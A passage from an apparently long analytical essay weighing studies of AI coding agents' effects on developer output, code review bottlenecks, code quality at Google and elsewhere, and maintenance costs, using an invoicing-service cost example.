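| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | none counted | 1.3 times |

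The last column adds up the other three. The autocomplete figures come from people who adopted it in 2022 and the agent figures from people who adopted agents in 2025, so no single group of developers increased its code seventeenfold. For a programmer who already used autocomplete, the relevant gain in releases is the 20% from agents. That figure varies by tool. Claude Code's adopters made 29% more releases, while the estimates for Copilot's supervised agent and for Codex were close to zero. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether Claude Code is better or its adopters were more skilled.

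The release figures also cover only about one in eight of the agent users. They are percentage changes, which can't be calculated for anyone who made no releases in the weeks before adoption, so they leave those people out. If AI helped someone publish a program for the first time, the figures don't include that release.

Several checks suggest that at least part of the gain is probably real. Adopters and their matches followed similar paths before adoption. The 11% rise in pull requests from autocomplete falls within the 6% to 46% range found in randomized trials of Copilot at three companies. Demirer and colleagues also applied their method to two tools without AI, a paid GitHub subscription and Docker, which packages programs so that they run on any server. Activity rose briefly after people adopted either tool, then soon fell back. The subscription had no lasting effect, and Docker's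 users ended up making 23% more commits, compared with 109% for users of supervised agents. Finally, the effect on Claude Code's earliest adopters rose sharply after Anthropic released a better model, Opus 4.5, in November 2025, which a busy spell at the time of adoption wouldn't explain.

All these figures cover public code. In November 2025, the researchers' method identified only about a quarter of the people using unsupervised agents on GitHub, though 73% of those people's agent use was in public projects.

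### How firm the 0.25 is

Demirer and colleagues estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ, from autocomplete alone, because it helps only with the bottom layer. They took the 228% rise in lines of code, a factor of 3.28, and applied the pass-through formula five times to predict the gain at each later layer. They assumed that σ and θ (the weight of the input from below) were the same at every layer, and searched for the values that brought the predictions closest to the measured gains. The best fit was σ = 0.25 and θ = 0.75. The first step, from lines to files, looks like this:

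[0.75 × 3.28^(−3) + 0.25]^(−1/3) = 1.54

The model thus predicts 54% more files, and the measured figure was 51%. The later predictions are also fairly close.

But the low value of σ comes mostly from that first step, where a 228% gain shrinks to 51%, and the number of lines is the least reliable of the six measures. Suppose much of the extra code was padding, and useful code rose by only 60%. The last column below shows the model's predictions for that case, with σ = 1 and the same θ.

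| Output | Measured gain | σ = 0.25, code up 228% | σ = 1, useful code up 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files changed | 51% | 54% | 42% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% | 30% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 19% | 22% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 13% | 16% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% | 12% |

The second set of predictions fits only slightly less well, and at σ = 1 there is no limit to what more code can achieve. Demirer and colleagues reply that padding shouldn't matter for autocomplete, since the programmer accepts or rejects every suggestion. That reduces the problem, but programmers may well accept suggestions longer than what they would have typed. Demirer and colleagues themselves call the exercise suggestive. The drop from pull requests to releases is better evidence of a bottleneck, because it doesn't depend on how long the code is.

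Under the fitted model, a 741% rise in lines of code would raise releases by about 9% if supervised agents did nothing except write code. Measured releases rose 20%, so agents seem to help with the later stages too.

### More apps, but no more use

Demirer and colleagues counted new programs in Apple's App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store for browser add-ons, and SourceForge, an older site for desktop software. Apple's store gained between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome add-ons rose from around 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026, though the rise began in 2024, before most people had agents. New Google Play apps fell over a long period to about 42,000 a month in January 2025, then recovered to 60,000. SourceForge showed no acceleration in new programs. These counts don't measure whether anyone uses the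 new software, and it only helps people if they do.

The researchers then added up how much use each month's new apps attracted in their first three months, measured by downloads or, in Apple's store, by the number of ratings. The totals didn't rise in any of the stores, even where the number of apps had doubled. The share of new apps that almost nobody used went up. In Apple's store, the share with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%, and the share of Chrome add-ons with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

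Demirer and colleagues offer two explanations but can't distinguish between them. The extra apps may be poor, or people may have limited attention for new apps, however good they are. If the second explanation is right, AI has made apps cheaper to produce but not easier to sell.

They also conclude that the extra apps haven't matched people's tastes better, since a well-matched app would attract at least a few users. That goes a little too far, because if the number of new apps doubles while the share that reaches ten ratings falls from 21% to 14%, the number that reach ten ratings still rises by a third. An app for a sports club may also be very useful to 30 people who never rate it. The data are still evidence against a surge of new apps that large numbers of people want, at least up to early 2026.

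### Inside 718 companies

Much commercial software never appears on public GitHub or in an app store. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses data on such software from Jellyfish, a company whose product tracks what engineering teams do. The August version covers 300 million work events, such as code changes, task updates and meetings, at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026.

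Firms adopted AI tools at different times, partly because security checks, legal approval and pilot projects take longer at some firms than at others. Chen and Stratton compared the change at firms that had just adopted a tool with the change over the same months at firms that hadn't yet adopted one. The difference is the effect of AI if both groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, which is plausible but not certain.

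The early assistants made little difference. Lines of code rose by 12%, commits by 9% and pull requests by 5%, and only the rise in commits was clearly above zero. After firms adopted agents, lines of code rose by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%.

Chen and Stratton measured finished work using Jira, a program in which teams list their tasks, called issues. An issue counts as resolved once its code is running in the live product. Agents had a small positive effect on resolved issues, but Chen and Stratton couldn't distinguish it from zero, and they could rule out a rise of more than 12%. The result was similar for epics, which are whole features or projects. To check whether firms were taking on bigger issues instead of more of them, they used machine learning to predict how long each issue would take an engineer, and the average predicted time didn't change.

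Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) is typical of the press coverage, but its headline is stronger than the evidence. The data don't exclude a 12% rise in finished software, which would mean that about half of the 23% gain in pull requests had reached users.

Chen and Stratton trace the shortfall to review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, and reviewers left more comments and asked for revisions to a larger share of changes. So reviewers had more changes to read, and each change also seems to have needed more work. That extra work is a different problem from the one in Demirer and colleagues' model, where review effort limits output even if the code is as good as before. Better AI models could reduce it directly by writing changes that reviewers accept the first time.

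A firm could also use AI to do the same work with fewer engineers, and then the number of resolved issues wouldn't rise. Chen and Stratton found no sign of this in overall employment, and could rule out a fall of more than 2.9%. Their estimate for engineers was also close to zero but much less precise, allowing for a fall of up to 13.8%.

### A company that told its engineers to double their output

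In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The company put no limit on spending for AI tools and had many new projects, so conditions for raising output with AI were close to ideal. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

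The company reached its target in the tenth month. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. But output also rose among developers who weren't recorded as using AI, so He and colleagues compared each developer's change in output after starting to use AI with the change among coworkers in the same months. Their main estimate is a 1.46-fold gain at April's level of AI use. Starting to use AI accounts for about 12%, and the rest grew with the amount of AI-written code a developer had accumulated.

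AI's effect on the whole company was probably between those two figures. The 1.46 leaves out anything that helped everyone at once, such as automated reviewers, and the 2.09 is right only if AI caused the entire rise. Some of the researchers' other methods gave lower estimates, including one of only 14% for the average effect of adoption. Productive people may also use AI more because they have more work to do, which would exaggerate the part of the gain that grows with use.

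Developers don't seem to have split jobs into smaller pull requests to meet the company's target, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. New features per developer rose 2.1 times, bug fixes 2.6 times, and dependency updates, tests and cleanup 1.9 times. Developers were active on about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain. These figures don't measure the quality of the new features, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the extra bug fixes dealt with old faults or new ones.

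Reviewers had trouble keeping up. The company's total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level and the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to deal with. The company made up the difference mainly by having people read less:

| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With an automated review | 19% | 84% |
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
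| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |

Human reviewers approved about half of all pull requests without comment, both before and after. Changes the company labeled as AI-written took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge than other changes of the same size by the same author. They drew slightly more comments but no more rounds of review. At Chen and Stratton's firms, by contrast, more changes needed revision.

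Waiting times show the bottleneck most clearly. Among pull requests that received a written comment, the slowest tenth waited at least 63 hours before the surge, 114 hours at the peak and about 73 hours in 2026. Waiting times across all pull requests improved much more, because a growing share received no written comment.

The share of reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change, stayed steady or fell slightly. This suggests that quality didn't collapse, although many kinds of defect don't lead to a revert. Other companies are making the same shift. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites GitHub figures showing that Copilot has done more than 60 million reviews and that over one in five reviews on the site now involves an agent.

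### Why the three studies differ

| Study | Who adopted AI | Pull requests | Finished work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demirer and colleagues | Individuals with public code | +65% from supervised agents, 2.5 times with all tools | Releases up 20% from supervised agents, 30% with all tools |
| Chen and Stratton | Whole firms | +23% from agents | Resolved issues up by 12% at most |
| He and colleagues | Individuals at one company | +46% to +109% | No measure |

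The gap between 23% and 46% may come mostly from different definitions of an adopter. Chen and Stratton count everyone at a firm as an adopter once the firm adopts agents, including engineers who never use them. If half the engineers use agents and submit 46% more pull requests, the firm's total rises by 23%.

Demirer and colleagues' larger figures are averages of individual percentages, so a hobbyist's increase from one commit a week to three gets the same weight as a professional's increase from 20 to 30. Supervised agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers, but by only 62% among the most active quarter. Because the most active quarter write most of the code, the 62% figure is the better guide to what a company should expect.

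The age of the code also matters. At the company He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022, and by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. This fits METR's early 2025 trial, in which AI slowed developers down in large, mature projects. Many of the 718 firms in Chen and Stratton's study presumably have a lot of old code.

The owner of a small public project can publish a release whenever they like, but at a company, an issue normally isn't resolved until colleagues have approved the code and put it into the live product. It therefore makes sense that AI would increase releases more than resolved issues. The code-analysis firm GitClear, whose figures Osmani also cites, found a similar gap, with heavy AI users writing roughly four times as much code but delivering only about 12% more. GitClear's Bill Harding says part of that 12% is because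 stronger developers are more likely to use AI.

### From output to cost

If developers work the same hours and make 30% more releases, each release takes about 23% less labor (1 − 1/1.3). With the 20% gain from supervised agents alone, the saving is 17%. A 12% rise in resolved issues with the same staff would save 11% of the labor per issue. If the number of engineers had also fallen by 13.8%, the largest drop consistent with Chen and Stratton's data, the saving would be 23%, but both figures are unlikely to be at their limits.

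Several things could make the 23% wrong:

- Developers may work longer hours. Nobody recorded the hours of the GitHub developers, and people who enjoy a new tool may spend more evenings with it. If hours rose by 8%, as active days did at He and colleagues' company, the saving would be 17%. If they rose by 30%, there would be none.
- An average of percentages can exaggerate the total. Suppose one developer goes from two releases a year to three, and another from 20 to 22. The average gain is 30%, but together they make only 14% more releases, and labor per release falls by 12%.
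- Other people's time counts. If colleagues spend longer reviewing an adopter's code, the cost has moved to them.
- Releases may change. If AI makes it easy to issue a new version for every small fix, the saving per release overstates the saving per function. If each release does more than before, it understates it.
- AI isn't free. He and colleagues' company spent $856 per developer on Claude Code in April 2026, up from $42 the previous July. For a developer who works 160 hours a month at $100 an hour, that adds about 5% to the cost and cuts the saving from 23% to 19%.
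- Repairs come later. A release that needs more fixing afterward can cost more over its life even if it was cheaper to produce.

Labor per release is also different from unit cost, which includes years of operation that these studies don't cover. The 23% is best read as a rough estimate of the labor AI had saved per release by early 2026. It is probably too high for a typical company.

The spending figures do show that computing costs hadn't cancelled out the gain in code. At the same $100 an hour, a 46% rise in pull requests cuts the labor cost of each one by 32%, and paying for Claude Code reduces that saving to 28%. But the company's AI bill per pull request rose more than tenfold in nine months, so this could change.

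### Why finished software lags behind code

The limit may not be permanent, because how much code people have to read seems to be partly a matter of policy. The company in He and colleagues' study got around the limit within a year by letting people read less, and the agents on GitHub raised releases by about twice as much as extra code alone would have. Some decisions will still need a person, though. The longer reviews at the firms in Chen and Stratton's study also fit the opposite explanation, that the limit is permanent because people have to understand a change before they can responsibly release it.

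Companies may also be slow to reorganize. He and colleagues compare AI with the computers that businesses bought from the 1970s to the 1990s, which brought gains only after firms changed how they worked and trained their staff. Their evidence partly supports this explanation. Output barely changed when the company announced its target, and the full gain took ten months. But individual developers improved little with time alone. Their average gain was 1.32 times after three months with AI, 1.27 after six and 1.41 after nine, and it depended much more on how heavily they used the tools than on how long they had used them. A company that buys licenses and waits may therefore see little improvement.

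Jellyfish suggests that many firms, out of caution, use AI for old bugs and maintenance but not for important new features. This may be true of some firms in its data, although new features more than doubled at the company with the target. Jellyfish sells software for measuring this kind of work, so it has an interest in telling firms that better management would solve the problem.

The data are also old by AI standards. All three studies end in March or April 2026, except for a few app-store figures. If AI time horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, they roughly quadrupled between then and November. The jump among Claude Code's early users after Opus 4.5 suggests that better models raise output. But He and colleagues found no extra gain for AI users after any new model came out. This is weak evidence, because only 36 developers at the company had worked a month without AI after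 the last of those models appeared.

Newer data don't seem to have changed the findings much so far. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) describes a November update of Chen and Stratton's paper, with data up to August 2026 on 720,542 engineers. Woodruff had argued that companies now produce code faster than developers can read it, and sees the update as support for that argument.

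The remaining explanation is that the gains are real but the measures don't capture them. Jellyfish found that pull requests written with AI contain 18% more code, and suggests that engineers spend some of the time they save on tests, careful reviews and cleaning up old code. This work doesn't increase the number of resolved issues. Chen and Stratton's check on the size of issues would probably detect bigger tasks, but not better work on a task of the same size. Small private tools, like the chart of late payments that an engineer wouldn't have made by hand, may not appear in any of these counts. If this explanation is right, the benefits should appear later as fewer faults and cheaper maintenance.

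Review is probably the main limit for now, and companies could probably loosen it faster than they have. The company in He and colleagues' paper loosened it the most, partly by merging a lot of code that no person had commented on. Whether that made its software cheaper depends on how much of that code its engineers will later have to fix.

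## Is AI-written code as reliable and as cheap to maintain?

If the code merged without human comments at He and colleagues' company needs much more fixing than handwritten code, the company has only moved work to later years. The invoicing service's budget has 300 hours for writing components and 300 for maintenance and operation. If AI cut the writing to zero hours but doubled maintenance and operation to 600, the service would still take 1,000 hours in total.

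Researchers have measured much smaller savings, which a smaller rise in maintenance would cancel. An 18% cut in coding time, like that of METR's returning developers, would save the firm 72 of its 400 coding hours, and a 24% rise in maintenance time would cancel that saving.

### How upkeep absorbs a gain in speed

In *You Need AI That Reduces Maintenance Costs*, software consultant James Shore models how maintenance (bug fixes, cleanup and library updates, but not new features) builds up. In his model, each month of writing code creates 10 days of maintenance in the following year and 5 days in each later year that the code exists. A new team spends all its time on new code at first, but maintenance takes up more than half its time after 31 months and about seven eighths after ten years.

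Shore then gives the team an AI agent at the end of its third year. If the agent doubles how much code the team writes but each piece takes twice as much work to maintain, the team's output of new code falls back to its old level in about five months, and then drops below what it would have been without AI. If the code is as easy to maintain as before, the gain lasts 19 months. Giving up the agent doesn't solve the problem, because the extra code still needs upkeep. Shore concludes that a team that writes code twice as fast needs code that takes half as much work to maintain.

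The 10 and 5 days are what Shore imagines a crowd of developers might answer. Shore has worked mostly with late-stage startups, and says their teams slowed down badly after five to nine years, though not as badly as in the model. Those teams may have had less upkeep, or they may have left bugs unfixed, hired more people or started again.

Shore's condition is also stricter than necessary for lowering unit cost. A team with twice as much software has more to maintain and may have less time for new features, but each function can still cost less. The table below applies Shore's figures to code that takes 20 working days to write by hand and stays in use for ten years. Maintaining it takes 10 days in the first year and 5 days in each of the next nine, for a total of 55 days.

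| Effect of AI | Writing (days) | Upkeep (days) | Total (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20 | 55 | 75 |
| Halves writing, doubles upkeep | 10 | 110 | 120 |
| Halves writing, leaves upkeep the same | 10 | 55 | 65 |
| Halves both | 10 | 27.5 | 37.5 |

If AI halves the writing time and leaves upkeep the same, the code costs 13% less, but an 18% rise in upkeep would cancel that saving. If the code lasted only two years, it would need only 15 days of upkeep, so upkeep would have to rise by 67% to cancel the saving. A firm can therefore accept code that is harder to maintain in a program it expects to replace soon.

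The model also assumes that people do maintenance at the same speed as before. Shore acknowledges in a postscript that AI could speed up maintenance, even if the code is no easier to maintain. If each repair took half as long, the 55 days would become 27.5, just as if the code had been better.

*Speed at the cost of quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) may be the closest thing to a test of the model. It studied open-source projects that adopted Cursor. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) reports in its summary of the study that output jumped at first, but automated warnings about the code rose by 30% and its complexity by 41%, and development later slowed down. Shore predicts this pattern, though the tools in the study dated from early 2025 or before.

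### What researchers can measure

The best test would compare the hours people spend keeping AI-written and human-written code working over its life, for code that does the same job. Nobody seems to have published one. Coding agents only became common in 2025, and few companies record which lines AI wrote. Researchers use other measures instead, some much closer to lifetime cost than others.

| Measure | How well it tracks lifetime cost |
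|---|---|
| Later bug fixes | Fairly well, though one fix may take minutes and another a week |
| Computing and memory use | Directly, but it is a small part of the cost of many programs |
| Review comments and rework | Directly, but only before the merge. A fault that a reviewer catches won't need fixing later |
| Reverts | Partly. They cover only changes bad enough to undo |
| Whether a maintainer would accept the code | Partly. It is an expert's forecast mixed with personal taste |
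| Static analysis warnings | It depends on the warning. A memory error can cause a crash, while an untidy file may never matter |
| Duplication and complexity | Indirectly, by making later changes slower or riskier |
| Length, spacing and naming | Hardly at all. These are mostly style, unless they make the code hard to read |

Static analysis scans code for suspicious patterns without running it. Many studies of AI-written code rely on it because it takes few resources and works on millions of lines.

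### AI-written C++ at Google

The most detailed comparison comes from Google. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) covers 3.52 million code changes in all languages from April 2025 to April 2026, and closely examines 10.46 million lines of C++. C++ gives programmers direct control over memory, so small choices in the code can affect how fast a program runs.

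Most studies have to guess which code AI wrote. Google's editing tools recorded whether each byte of new code came from a person or an AI tool, and Tran and colleagues traced those records to the lines that survived review. If AI and a person each wrote part of a line, they split any warning about it in proportion to how much each had written. AI's share of new code with a known source rose from 29% to 69% over the year. The records combine autocomplete with agents and old models with new ones, so the results can't show how good the latest models are.

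This table gives the number of warnings per thousand lines of AI-written C++, relative to human-written C++.

| Type of warning | AI rate relative to human rate |
|---|---|
| Outdated functions | 1.41 |
| Unnecessary copying and memory allocation | 1.39 |
| Interfaces and coupling | 1.15 |
| Unused or redundant code | 0.97 |
| Misuse of other code's functions | 0.93 |
| Unclear code | 0.86 |
| Use of memory at the wrong time or by the wrong owner | 0.71 |

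Copying and coupling account for 82% of the excess in the categories where AI did worse. Coupling is the extent to which one part of a program depends on the details of another, and too much of it makes every change risky. But 99% of the coupling warnings came from two checks on header files, which list what a piece of code offers to the rest of a C++ program. One check looks for missing or unneeded references to headers, and the other for code in a header that belongs elsewhere. These faults are mostly untidiness, and software can correct many of them, so they aren't good evidence that AI designs programs badly.

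The copying warnings matter more. About half of them concern code that copies data when it could have handed over the original. Over the year, the computing power used by mostly AI-written functions grew to 1.31 times its starting level, compared with 1.25 times for mostly human-written ones, a gap of about 5%. The gap in memory use was about 8%. Gaps of this size are expensive for a company with Google's data centers but would hardly matter to the invoicing firm. If the firm spent $5,000 on servers over the life of its service, 8% would be $400.

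AI-written changes also took more work to review. They drew 39% more comments overall and 92% more comments that the programmer had to address before merging. They took 19% longer to merge and failed to build about 30% more often. Tran and colleagues call these comparisons unadjusted. The median AI-written change had 89 lines and the median human-written one had 33, so size could explain a lot of the difference, and AI-written code may well have drawn fewer comments per line.

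After the merge, programmers reverted AI-written code about 10% less often. This could mean that reviewers had caught the serious faults, or that they had checked AI-written changes more carefully. But sanitizers, which detect errors such as memory misuse while a program runs, reported problems about 30% more often in AI-written changes. This conflicts with the static analysis, which had suggested that AI made fewer memory mistakes.

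Tran and colleagues conclude that the cost of AI-written code has moved from sudden failures to chronic maintenance and computing bills. Their evidence on computing bills is fairly good, but they inferred the maintenance costs mostly from warnings and did not measure the hours people spent maintaining the code after release.

Tran and colleagues also tested whether better instructions would help. An agent rewrote 50 C++ functions that each had at least one efficiency warning. When the instructions named the faults to avoid, the average number of warnings fell from 1.26 to 1.12, or 11%. The efficiency score, where 0.5 means as efficient as the original, rose from 0.294 to 0.385, so the new versions were still less efficient more often than they were more efficient. The instructions removed only some of the faults, even though the researchers attribute the faults largely to poor default settings.

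### Extra work for experienced developers

Maintenance may also cost more if it falls on the people whose time is most valuable. In *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025) examined whether this happened in open-source projects owned by Microsoft. GitHub released a preview of Copilot in June 2021 that officially supported five languages, including Python and JavaScript. Xu and colleagues compared 1,660 projects in the supported languages with 1,095 in others, such as Java and C++, from a year before the release to a year after.

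Projects in the supported languages gained about 18% more lines of code and 4% more pull requests. Each pull request also needed more rework, with 2.4% more follow-up commits before the project accepted it. The least active quarter of contributors made 43.5% more commits. The most active quarter, whom Xu and colleagues call core developers, reviewed 6.5% more pull requests and made 19% fewer commits of their own.

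Xu and colleagues attribute the fall in core developers' commits to AI helping less experienced people submit more code, which the core developers then had to check and correct. But the extra reviews seem too few to explain the fall. Core developers had averaged 166 reviews and 976 commits a year. Xu and colleagues estimate that after Copilot, each did about ten more reviews a year and made 164 fewer commits. Each extra review would have to take a very long time to account for that many commits.

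The way Xu and colleagues identified the core developers probably also contributed. They chose them by how active they had been before Copilot, and people who have just had an unusually busy year tend to be less busy in the next one. The comparison with other languages should remove some of this effect, but perhaps not all of it. The evidence for extra reviewing is also weak, because in the main analysis it just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Xu and colleagues also couldn't tell which individuals used Copilot.

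They treat rework as a measure of technical debt, but rework done before a merge removes that debt. Although it takes time, it leaves the next programmer with better code. A project that accepted the same pull requests without asking for changes would have had less rework and more technical debt.

The results are a useful early warning about who has to check AI-written code, but they describe an autocomplete tool from 2021. More recent company data, such as Chen and Stratton's, are a better guide to how much review work agents create.

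### What happens to the code later

Sawada and colleagues studied 508 files that agents had added to 100 popular open-source projects in the first months of 2025 or shortly before, and 508 files that people had added to the same projects over the same period. They counted the changes made to each file after it was merged, up to the end of January 2026.

In the first month, agent-written files changed about half as often as human-written ones. The gap narrowed from the fourth month on. Over the whole period, the ag 
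ents' files had 9% fewer changes than the human-written files (1,543 versus 1,695) and 36% fewer bug fixes (181 versus 284). Changes to the agents' files also tended to affect a smaller share of the lines.

This is the best evidence here that AI-written code doesn't need more repairs, but the number of changes doesn't show how many hours they took. Sawada and colleagues warn that developers may leave a file alone because they don't understand it, or because little of the program uses it. The files may also have served different purposes, even though they came from the same projects. If developers gave agents the simple parts and wrote the payment code themselves, the agents' files would have needed fewer fixes even if the code was worse. New features made up 22% of the changes to agent-written files, against 15% for the others, which could mean the agents had left out things people needed.

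*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, by Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), suggests the opposite. They searched GitHub for comments such as "generated by ChatGPT" and, after removing false matches, had 19,816 AI-written files. They compared these with 36,467 human-written files from the same projects, in the same languages and of similar length where possible. Within 90 days, people had changed 2.0% of the AI-written files and 0.3% of the human-written ones.

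That is nearly seven times as many, but 98% of the AI-written files had no changes. The comparison may also be uneven, because some of the human-written code was probably uploaded in bulk after it was finished. The commits that added it changed 345 files on average, compared with 93 for AI-written code. People who credit ChatGPT in a comment may not be typical AI users, and many of them presumably pasted code from a chatbot that couldn't see the rest of the project. The agents in Sawada and colleagues' sample could read the project before they wrote anything, which may partly explain why the two studies disagree.

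### Duplication and security flaws

A common complaint about AI is that it duplicates code. If a programmer fixes a fault in one copy and misses another, the fault stays in the product. GitClear has warned for several years that duplication is growing as AI tools spread. The company sells software that measures developers' work, so it benefits when managers worry about code quality. A rise across the industry also can't show whether AI wrote the copies.

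Mao and colleagues found that 18.7% of lines in AI-written files were duplicates, compared with 25.9% in human-written files. Nearly all of the difference came from code that appeared in more than one file. They think this is because people reuse templates and shared pieces of code, while AI writes each piece from scratch.

Code written from scratch isn't clearly easier to maintain. If an invoicing service has five slightly different routines for reading dates, a duplicate checker may miss them, but an engineer still has to check all five when the service adds a country. Low duplication is a good sign for maintenance only if the code uses one shared routine instead of several similar ones.

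The same study found about twice as many high-risk security warnings in AI-written code as in human-written code, 0.93 per thousand lines compared with 0.46. Critical warnings, the most serious kind, were slightly rarer in AI-written code, at 0.042 compared with 0.052. The results depended heavily on the programming language, so a single overall figure for the security of AI-written code isn't very informative. AI-written JavaScript had more than three times as many high-risk warnings as human-written JavaScript, but in TypeScript, a closely related language, AI-written code had a tenth as many.

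Security warnings matter more to lifetime cost than most other warnings, even though they can be false alarms. One real flaw in the code that handles bank details could cost the invoicing firm more than it saved by using AI.

### Would maintainers accept the code?

Automatic tests miss much of what makes code expensive to change, so some researchers ask the people who would maintain it. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes, most of which had passed automatic tests, and 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. The maintainers didn't know which changes were AI-written.

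The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, although the projects had already merged all of them. METR therefore divided each AI model's acceptance rate by 68%. For example, a model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, they would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

Some rejections were about style or the project's conventions. Others were more serious, because the change broke other code or didn't solve the problem. METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favored AI. But the models got only one attempt, which put them at a disadvantage to people, who can normally respond to the reviewer's comments and try again. METR thinks better prompts could fix many of the problems.

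A rejected change doesn't add to maintenance. It requires a review and another attempt, and if that attempt succeeds, the project still gets good code. The result is more worrying for companies that merge whatever passes the tests, because their products then include changes that maintainers would have rejected.

The newest model in METR's study was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from 2025. Later models have been tested on a harder benchmark of the same kind, which Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes. More than 20 open-source developers set the tasks from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each. The graders check correctness, test quality, style, and whether the change stays within the scope of the task. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, an agent gets a copy of the project and works alone on one problem.

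Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published in October, uses larger tasks, with reference solutions that change 67% more files and 89% more lines on average than those in version 1.1. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, down from 54.6% on the earlier version, and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%. In November, Anthropic reported a score of 49.1% for its newer Claude Fable 5.2.

Fable's 49.1% is an average score, not the share of its changes that maintainers would merge. A change that fails an essential requirement scores zero, and any other change gets a weighted share of the points. If half the changes failed and the rest averaged 98% of the points, the score would be 49%. It would be about the same if a third failed and the rest averaged 74%. In the second case, the firm would have more usable changes but also more small faults to correct or live with.

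Comparing the score with METR's result also wouldn't show whether AI has improved, because the human-written fixes in METR's sample changed only about 17 lines on average, while FrontierCode's tasks are designed to be difficult. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, says that models still struggle to work out what users want, respect unstated constraints and foresee the long-term effects of a change. Those weaknesses are likely to make code expensive to maintain, and they are hard to detect with ordinary tests.

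### When AI does the maintenance

AI-written code can be worse and still cost less to maintain if AI also does the maintenance. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude Fable 5 model had completed a migration across 50 million lines of code at the payments company Stripe. A migration replaces an old way of doing something throughout a program. Stripe reported that the model took a day, and that a whole team would have needed more than two months by hand. These claims come from the model's maker and an early customer, and migrations are repetitive work that suits agents. But migrations are also a large and expensive part of maintaining old software.

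AI can also correct some faults common in AI-written code. ECO, a system mentioned by Tran and colleagues, uses language models to find and rewrite inefficient C++ in large data centers. At the company that told its engineers to double their output, bug fixes per developer more than doubled, and the share of reverts did not rise.

AI can also create maintenance work by reporting faults that don't exist. Xu and colleagues cite cURL, an open-source project that in January 2026 stopped paying for reports of security flaws, after AI-written reports overwhelmed its reviewers without leading to useful fixes. Better models should produce fewer false reports, but someone will still have to check what they report.

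Suppose AI-written code in the invoicing service needs 30% more maintenance, but agents halve the time each job takes. Maintenance then falls from 300 hours to 195 (300 × 1.3 × 0.5), not counting the cost of the agents. The firm would save engineers' time as long as the code needed less than twice as much maintenance as before. None of the studies here suggests that total maintenance would double or more, although none measured it directly.

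It is less clear that agents already halve the time. People made 83% of the later changes to the agent-written files in Sawada and colleagues' sample. Those changes ended in January 2026. Agents have improved since then, and companies may now give them more of this work. But an engineer who steps in when the agent fails may need longer than usual, because nobody at the firm has read the code.

The firm would then depend on the agent for maintenance as well as new code. If the agent became much more expensive, the firm's engineers would have to learn a program none of them had written, and the extra 30% of maintenance would remain.

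## How much work remains in structural code?

An engineer who takes over a program that nobody at the firm has read must learn how its parts fit together before changing any of them. Many skeptics expect the remaining cost of software to be concentrated in this structural code. Whether they are right depends on how many hours the code takes and how much of it AI can write. People often estimate the hours from figures on how developers spend their time, but those figures don't measure time spent on structural code.

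### Where developers' time goes

The claim that writing and testing code take only 25% to 35% of the work comes from Bain's *Technology Report* (2025). Bain surveyed software-as-a-service teams, each with roughly 2,000 to 20,000 full-time employees, about the time from first idea to product launch. The figure therefore leaves out work after launch, which accounts for 300 of the 1,000 hours in the invoicing example. It may also include days when a project was waiting for someone.

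Coding takes up much more of the invoicing firm's time than that. Components and structural code account for 400 of its 700 hours before launch, or 57%, even without counting testing. A small firm with one product may well need less planning than a company with thousands of engineers. But if Bain's figure is typical, the example exaggerates what a large company can save on code. Bain, which sells advice on reorganizing software development, reports gains of 10% to 15% for teams with AI assistants, and 25% to 30% at some companies that also reorganized the rest of the process.

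The other popular figure, 52 minutes of coding a day, comes from the *Global Code Time Report* by Software, a company whose products measure the work of engineering teams. Its editor plugin recorded when more than 250,000 developers were writing or editing code between July and October 2021. The company averaged each person's time over 90 days and took the median for workdays. It estimated that developers spent another 41 minutes a day in their editors reading code, reviewing pull requests and looking at documentation.

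Fifty-two minutes is 11% of an eight-hour day, and the two figures together come to 19%. But the plugin didn't record work outside the editor, such as sketching a design or thinking about a bug on a walk. The sample also included anyone who had coded on at least 7 of the previous 30 days, so some participants may not have programmed full time.

WakaTime, which makes a similar plugin, reports that more than 500,000 developers programmed for an average of 51 minutes a day in 2025, almost the same as the older figure. They programmed for 61 million hours in total, an average of at most 122 hours each. At 51 minutes a day, that is only about 144 days, so the daily average seems to leave out days without any programming.

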